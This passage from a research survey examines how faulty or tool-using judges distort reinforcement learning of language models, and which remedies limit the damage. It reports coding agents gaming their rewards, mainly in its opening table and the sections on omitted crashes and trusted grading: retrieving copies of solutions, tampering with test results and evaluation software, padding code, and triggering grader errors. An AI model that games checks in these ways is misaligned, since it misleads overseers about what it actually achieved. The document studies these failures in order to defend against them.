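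*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen team that develops Alibaba's language models, gives the most detailed figures. The team trained coding agents with tests that examine only the finished program, so a working fix passes whether the agent wrote it or found someone else's. The team reviewed an agent's training runs for such shortcuts and compared how often the runs passed.

| Behaviour | Share of runs | Passed the tests |
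|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100% | 60.0% |
| Retrieved a copy of the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looked up an outside fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Tampered with the expected test results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampered with the evaluation software | 8.3% | 41.5% |

These columns correspond roughly to the two quantities in the push formula, the frequency of a behaviour and its extra reward. Retrieving the solution was fairly rare but earned a high reward, so training would tend to reinforce it. Tampering was sometimes more common, but agents that tampered passed less often, perhaps because they tried it mainly on problems they couldn't solve. The comparison pools easy and hard tasks, whereas training compares answers to the same task, so the real incentives may differ.

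Such behaviour can become common. On three versions of a coding benchmark, an agent solved 28.6% of tasks through shortcuts before the team began filtering out poor tasks and monitoring its behaviour, and 0.6% afterwards. The share of tasks it solved legitimately rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

There is much less work on judges that use tools themselves. *The Verification Horizon*, published in June, is a partial exception to Gupta and Joshi's finding that nobody had studied training with such judges by September 2026. For web design tasks, the Qwen team built a judge that opens the policy's page in a live browser and tries it out as a user would. The team reports that the policy could earn more reward from judges that only read the code by writing longer code, and that the browser-using judge resisted this exploit. So although giving a judge a tool can create a way to exploit it, it can also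 make the judge harder to exploit. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the browser's own faults, such as a page that fails to load.

The later work doesn't fill this gap. Arunkumar and colleagues trained against a language-model judge that read explanations but used no tools. *Multi-step SWE* protects its checker against exploitation but doesn't trace how a tool fault changes a policy. The closest evidence on search still comes from Chen and colleagues' training runs, in which the judge read only saved pages.

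## What limits the damage, and at what cost?

A trainer can try to stop a tool error at the tool, when the judge gives its verdict, when software turns the verdict into a reward, or when the optimiser updates the policy. Each remedy works for some faults and misses others, and most of them require more computing time or labelled data, or lose some training signal.

### At the tool

Retrying a failed call takes fewer resources than any other remedy. If searches time out at random 5% of the time, one retry cuts the failure rate to 0.25%. Retrying can't help with Velmora's old website, because every search returns it.

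*iCoder-27B* (2026), a report on training a model to write chip designs and code for graphics processors, limits retries to a fixed list of infrastructure errors. Retrying ordinary rejections would give wrong answers extra chances to pass. If a judge wrongly accepts 7% of wrong answers and its errors are independent, about 20% of wrong answers will pass at least once in three tries.

The retry also has to happen before the model sees the error. *Belayer* (2026), on fault recovery in agent training, gives an example of a model that mistakes an infrastructure failure for a memory problem in its task, changes its next step and never exposes the real bug. To undo this, the training system has to restore the files, the running programs and the model's context to the same earlier point. Belayer covers only failures that the system detects, so a plausible wrong output would still reach the model.

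More reliable infrastructure seems to help training a lot. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes an audit in which about 16% of a coding model's early training attempts contained a failure caused by the sandbox. After repairs, this fell below 2%, and training collapses became about ten times rarer. The engineers fixed several problems, so we can't tell how much each repair contributed. This evidence comes from training coding models, not tool-using judges.

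A trainer can save search results once and reuse them, as Chen and colleagues did. This makes verdicts reproducible, but the saved pages get older as training goes on. A snapshot of Velmora's website from February 2026 would list Tomas Berg as mayor for the whole run, even if he had since left office. The trainer could refresh the snapshot, or make it correct again by adding "as of 1 February 2026" to the question.

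Dates would also help the judge to recognise old pages. The search judge that Badshah and colleagues built gets a date only if a result's title, snippet or address includes it. But an old page isn't always wrong. A 2019 profile of Ana Ruiz can still be used to check her date of birth, though not to check who is mayor now. Showing the judge the date may not be enough, since the agents that Yang and colleagues tested barely reacted to reliability scores. The studies of search judges discussed so far don't compare verdicts with and without dates.

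A second source can catch errors that the first one misses. Suppose two judges use different sources and make independent errors, and each wrongly accepts 10% of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 10% of right ones. If both judges must accept an answer, false accepts fall to 1% but false rejects rise to 19%. $J$, the measure of how well the rewards separate right from wrong answers, stays at 0.80. The trade may still be worthwhile because a policy can learn to exploit false accepts. If the system instead gives no verdict when the judges disagree, it decides 82% of cases and gets 1.2% of those wrong.

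Real errors are rarely independent, since sources often copy from each other. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the votes of nine leading models acting as judges together carried only about as much information as two independent votes. Gupta and Joshi found no tests of combined judges in training.

### When should a judge give no verdict?

Badshah and colleagues' method in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* is the most developed remedy for a judge that searches. The judge starts by deciding from memory whether an answer is true or false. If $p$ is the probability it gives to "true", its uncertainty is

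$$U = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

The judge's uncertainty is 0.69 when it is evenly split and 0.20 when it gives either verdict a 95% chance. If the uncertainty is at or below a threshold $t_1$, the system issues the verdict without searching. Otherwise it searches for the question, adds the top three results to the prompt, and runs the judge again. It issues the new verdict if the new uncertainty is at or below a second threshold, $t_2$, and abstains otherwise.

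Suppose the judge recalls Berg and assigns a 95% probability to 61 being right. The system would accept 61 without searching if $t_1$ were 0.25, but would search first if $t_1$ were 0.10.

To choose the thresholds, the researchers ran the judge both ways on questions with known labels. For each pair of thresholds, they counted the verdicts the system would issue, $m$, and how many of these would be wrong, $w$. The share $w/m$ could be low by luck, so they used the Clopper-Pearson bound, which is the error rate $R$ at which $w$ or fewer errors would have only a 5% chance:

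$$P(\text{at most } w \text{ errors in } m \text{ verdicts} \mid R) = 0.05$$

With 200 issued verdicts and 20 errors, the observed error rate is 10% and the upper bound is about 14.2%. These thresholds would meet a 15% target but not a 10% one. With 1,000 verdicts and 100 errors, the observed rate would be the same, but the bound would be about 11.7%. Among the threshold pairs that meet the target, the system uses the one that issues the most verdicts.

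Coverage is the share of cases in which the system issues a verdict. The table compares coverage with and without the search step at a 20% error target, for answers written by an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Question set | Judge | Memory only | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-14B | 87% | 100% |
| PopQA | Qwen3-4B | 4% | 100% |
| NQ-Open | Qwen3-8B | 7% | 82% |
| HotpotQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 85% |

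Average error rates on new questions stayed at or below the target in all 32 combinations of judge, question set and answering model. But the search results may deserve less credit for the coverage than the table suggests. In one control test, the researchers used the search prompt but left the space for results empty. For Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, coverage was 5% from memory, 57% with the empty prompt and 74% with real results. About three quarters of the gain therefore came without any evidence. (The paper's text puts coverage without search at no more than 7%, which contradicts its own table.)

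One possible explanation is that a judge told to look for support but given none rejects more answers. That improves accuracy if most answers are wrong, but it's little use for training. If 85% of answers are wrong, a judge that rejects everything has an error rate of 15%. It meets the 20% target with full coverage, but the policy learns nothing because every answer gets the same reward. A trainer would need separate limits on false accepts and false rejects.

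Stricter error targets leave more questions without a verdict. At a 5% target, the system issued verdicts on no more than 1% of NQ-Open questions, whichever judge it used. Better uncertainty estimates can let it judge more questions. With an add-on trained to predict whether Qwen3-8B's verdicts were right, the system issued verdicts on 44% of HotpotQA questions at a 10% target, up from 4%. The add-on needs labelled data and access to the judge's internal states.

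The guarantee also has a gap, because the 5% chance applies to a single pair of thresholds chosen in advance, but the system tries every pair and keeps the one with the highest coverage. With 1,000 labelled questions, there can be a million pairs, and some may pass by luck. The standard correction divides the 5% by the number of pairs, which raises the bound for 20 errors in 200 verdicts from 14.2% to about 25%. For Qwen3-8B at a 20% target, this correction cut coverage on NQ-Open from 82% to 5% and on HotpotQA from 74% to 30%, but left PopQA at 100%.

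Badshah and colleagues argue that the correction is much too strict, because neighbouring thresholds select almost the same cases. They used the uncorrected version for their main results. A trainer could avoid the problem by choosing thresholds on one labelled set and calculating a single bound on another, but this would require more labels.

Abstention can catch a tool fault only if the fault leaves the judge uncertain. Searching made Qwen3-8B less certain on 14% to 29% of questions. Its uncertainty on those questions rose by about 0.1 on average, and the second threshold can filter out many of these cases. A stale page that agrees with the judge's memory makes the judge more certain, so the system is more likely to issue the wrong verdict.

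### When the web or the policy changes

Badshah and colleagues repeated their searches for the same TriviaQA and HotpotQA questions about three months later. The overlap between the old and new top three results (from 0 to 1) was 0.30 for TriviaQA and 0.24 for HotpotQA. It was 0.47 and 0.40 when order was ignored, so part of the change was only in the ranking. The old thresholds still worked. At the 20% target, the error rate went from 16% to 15% on TriviaQA and stayed at 18% on HotpotQA, and coverage barely changed.

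This is encouraging for a trainer who can't recalibrate every week. However, the reference answers didn't change between the two searches, so the test shows only that different pages can support the same answers about equally well. How well the method works when the answer changes, as it did in Velmora, remains untested here.

A changing policy is a bigger problem, because the guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the labelled ones. Badshah and colleagues state that any change to the answering model requires recalibration, and training changes that model at every update. Suppose 1% of the verdicts the judge issues are on answers with a phrase that makes the search tool return misleading pages. If the judge is wrong on 80% of those and 9% of the rest, its overall error rate is 9.7%. If training spreads the phrase until it appears in half of the answers that receive verdicts, the error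 rate rises to 44.5%, even though the judge, the tool and the thresholds are the same.

A policy can also become harder to judge as it improves, even if it isn't exploiting the judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a study, conducted outside training, in which a verifier without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. Badshah and colleagues found that coverage for one judge on NQ-Open fell from 82% to 47% when a 70-billion-parameter model wrote the answers, even with thresholds calibrated for that model.

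Each recalibration needs new labels. On HotpotQA, 200 labelled questions gave 55% coverage at the 20% target, compared with 74% for 1,000. The method worked with real search errors and a judge that uses a tool. But the researchers tested it only in evaluation and without deliberately false results, so its value in training is unknown.

### Keeping crashes out of the reward

If a tool crashes and leaves no verdict, the software still has to handle the ungraded answer. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a paper on a scientific model from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes recording missing grading files, failed executions and unreadable verifier outputs separately from genuine task failures. The stated aim is to stop infrastructure errors from counting as successes. The training also used several other safeguards, so its results don't isolate the effect of this one.

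In *iCoder-27B*, a chip design gets 1 only if the test program explicitly confirms that it works, and 0 if the program finds that it fails. If there is still no verdict after a retry, the software records −1. The first version treated the absence of a failure message as success, so it rewarded designs whose tests had stopped early.

The −1 marks missing data, so the trainer must not use it as a reward. Suppose a group has one success, two failures and one crash. The table shows the advantages under four ways of handling the crash.

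| Treatment of the crash | Success | Each failure | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score it 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Use −1 as the reward | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Give it the average of the other three | +1.63 | −0.82 | 0 |
| Leave it out | +1.41 | −0.71 | no update |

Scoring a machine crash as 0 punishes the policy for a fault it didn't cause. A reward of −1 punishes it more and removes the penalty for real failures. Giving the crash the average reward lowers the group's standard deviation, which makes the other advantages about 15% larger. iCoder therefore leaves the crash out of the mean, the standard deviation and the update. It did this with fixed tests. Its report describes the change as a repair made during development and does not measure its separate effect on the final model.

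### Leaving out failed runs

Omitting crashed runs is fair when crashes are random, but hard tasks often crash more because they take longer, use more memory and need more searches. Answers that exceed a length limit give an idea of how large the difference can be. In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025), more than 75% of a model's answers to AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on the easier MATH500.

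If a trainer left out all answers above that limit, an average of two answers would remain in a group of eight on AIME, and about seven on MATH500. Assuming the answers exceed the limit independently, more than a third of AIME groups would have fewer than two answers left, and the policy could learn nothing from them.

Losing answers is especially costly when successes are rare. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, calculate the chance that a group of $n$ answers contains both a success and a failure. If each answer succeeds with probability $p$, it is

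$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

If a model has a 5% success rate on a hard task, the chance that at least one of eight answers succeeds is 34%. If crashes remove four of the answers, the chance falls to about 19%. Sampling four replacements restores it to 34% but takes more computing time.

Omissions can also distort a reported score. During iCoder's development, a limit on prompt length removed more than two thirds of one validation set without raising an error. The score then covered only the tasks with the shortest prompts.

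Leaving out answers that crash the checker also changes what the policy can gain from crashing it. Suppose 60% of answers in a group succeed, and the policy is partway through an attempt with a 20% chance of success. Finishing has an expected advantage of about $(0.2 - 0.6)/0.49 = -0.82$. If the checker crashes and the trainer omits the answer, there is no penalty, so training can favour crashing over finishing when an attempt is going badly. If crashes scored 0, crashing would have an expected advantage of about −1.22, and finishing would be the better choice.

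Experiments with overlong answers suggest that this can happen. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training in which answers cut off at the length limit no longer affected the policy. Under one version of this rule, the share of cut-off answers rose. Accuracy among the finished answers kept improving, so a trainer who tracked only those answers would have missed the problem. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, notes that Skywork's developers dropped the rule because it didn't help at higher length limits.

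A selective rule may work better. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), a paper on training coding models, performance improved quickly and then declined when every cut-off answer was left out. Leaving out only the cut-off answers that met further conditions, such as not repeating themselves, made training more stable and gave better final results. None of these experiments involved a crashing judge. A policy directly controls the length of its answers, but it can learn to crash a judge's tool only if something in its answers triggers the crash.

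Ideally, the trainer would omit crashes caused by the infrastructure and score those caused by the policy as failures. Pu and colleagues do this for coding agents but know of no exact way to tell the two apart. iCoder gives a score of 0 to any failure that isn't on its fixed list, so doubtful cases count against the policy. A trainer could also rerun the crashed answer alongside one that is known to work. If only the crashed answer fails again, it is probably at fault. iCoder also stops training if too large a share of answers has no verdict, which at least prevents a broken tool from going unnoticed.

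### Correcting the update

If some wrong verdicts get through, a trainer who knows the error rates can adjust for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. The backward correction changes the reward so that it's right on average. For a judge with false accept rate $\rho^+$ and false reject rate $\rho^-$, the standard formula is

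$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}$$

The solar-cell judge discussed earlier accepts 10.3% of wrong answers and rejects 16.6% of right ones, so the corrected rewards would be 1.23 for an accepted answer and −0.14 for a rejected one. Right answers would then receive 1 on average and wrong answers 0, as they would with a perfect judge.

Normalising the rewards within each group would cancel this correction, because shifting or scaling every reward by the same amount doesn't change the advantages. The trainer therefore has to apply the correction after normalisation, as Gupta and Joshi point out. The correction restores the signal's strength but also magnifies the random variation. With the weakest reward model in the earlier comparison ($J$ = 0.24), it would multiply both by about four.

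The forward correction needs only the false reject rate, $\rho^-$. It reweights accepted and rejected answers so that the average update points in the right direction. For example, it can give accepted answers a weight of $\rho^-$ and rejected ones $-(1-\rho^-)$. Right answers then have an average weight of zero and wrong ones $-J$, so training moves the policy away from wrong answers as long as $J$ is positive. To estimate $\rho^-$ during training, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck some of the rule checker's rejections. Gupta and Joshi put the share rechecked at about 10%.

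Gupta and Joshi ran a test with added false rejects that depended on the answer's format, and report a score of 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. Cai and colleagues' corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated one pair of rates from a small labelled set and gained up to 6.7 points with reward models for mathematics.

One pair of rates can't correct an error that varies by question. The earlier judge's $J$ averages 0.76 but is −0.5 on one question in ten. The backward correction divides every update by 0.76, which strengthens the push towards wrong answers on those questions by about a third.

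*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) tested this kind of error with wrong reference answers. Existing improvements to the training algorithm did no better than basic GRPO, and models trained on wrong answers scored 8% to 10% lower in mathematics than models trained on correct ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, the forward correction failed even with the true error rates. A stale search result is more like a wrong reference answer than a random mistake, so these corrections probably wouldn't help much with Velmora. Nobody seems to have tried them with tool-using judges or with errors that a policy can learn to trigger.

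### Checking rejections twice

In *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a rule checker first compares a mathematical answer with the reference. Only if it rejects the answer does a model with 1.5 billion parameters use the question, the answer and the reference to check whether the rejection was a mistake. This second check adds only 6% to the resources needed for training.

Average scores on four sets of mathematics problems rose from 51.8% to 54.5% for one policy and from 57.2% to 60.0% for another. Most of the gain came from a set of 250 problems chosen because their answers are hard to check. Without that set, the first policy gained only 0.2 points on average and the second 1.6.

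Rechecking only rejected answers can reduce false rejects, but it can't reduce false accepts and may add more. Suppose a rule checker makes no false accepts and rejects 10% of right answers. If the second check errs 10% of the time in each direction, false rejects fall to 1% of right answers, but false accepts rise from zero to 10% of wrong answers. $J$ falls slightly, from 0.90 to 0.89, and the policy might learn to exploit the new false accepts. Gupta and Joshi note that the TinyV paper doesn't report how often its small model wrongly accepts an answer.

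For a tool-using judge, a second check would make most sense after a search that found nothing or a test that failed to start. It would not help with the stale page that leads the judge to accept 61. TinyV uses no tools and was tested only on natural mistakes by mathematics checkers.

### Using a trusted source at intervals

Limiting the damage from errors that a policy can exploit requires a check that it can't exploit. In their arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty grader with a perfect one at regular intervals. As Gupta and Joshi summarise the results, where performance would have plateaued, using the perfect grader every ten steps meant that improvement was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required using it every two steps, and even then the policy kept producing the phrase that triggered the error.

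Perfect grades are easy to get for arithmetic but not for questions about the world. With 128 questions per step, as in the TinyV runs, a 200-step run would need 2,560 trusted reference answers to check every ten steps and 12,800 to check every two. One reference answer is enough to grade the whole group of responses to a question, which keeps the number down.

Another option is to repair the judge after someone finds the exploit. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers retrained a judge on phrases known to fool it. The average number of false accepts per training run fell from 655 to 42, and the retraining prevented all eight collapses that these errors had caused. But a new search found other phrases that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested any defence against exploitable errors during training, each on one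 task or a few models.

None of the seven used a judge with a search engine. In that setup, the trusted source can have the same faults as the tool. For example, a reference answer for Velmora written in February 2026 would be 61, and every trusted check since March would have rewarded the wrong answer.
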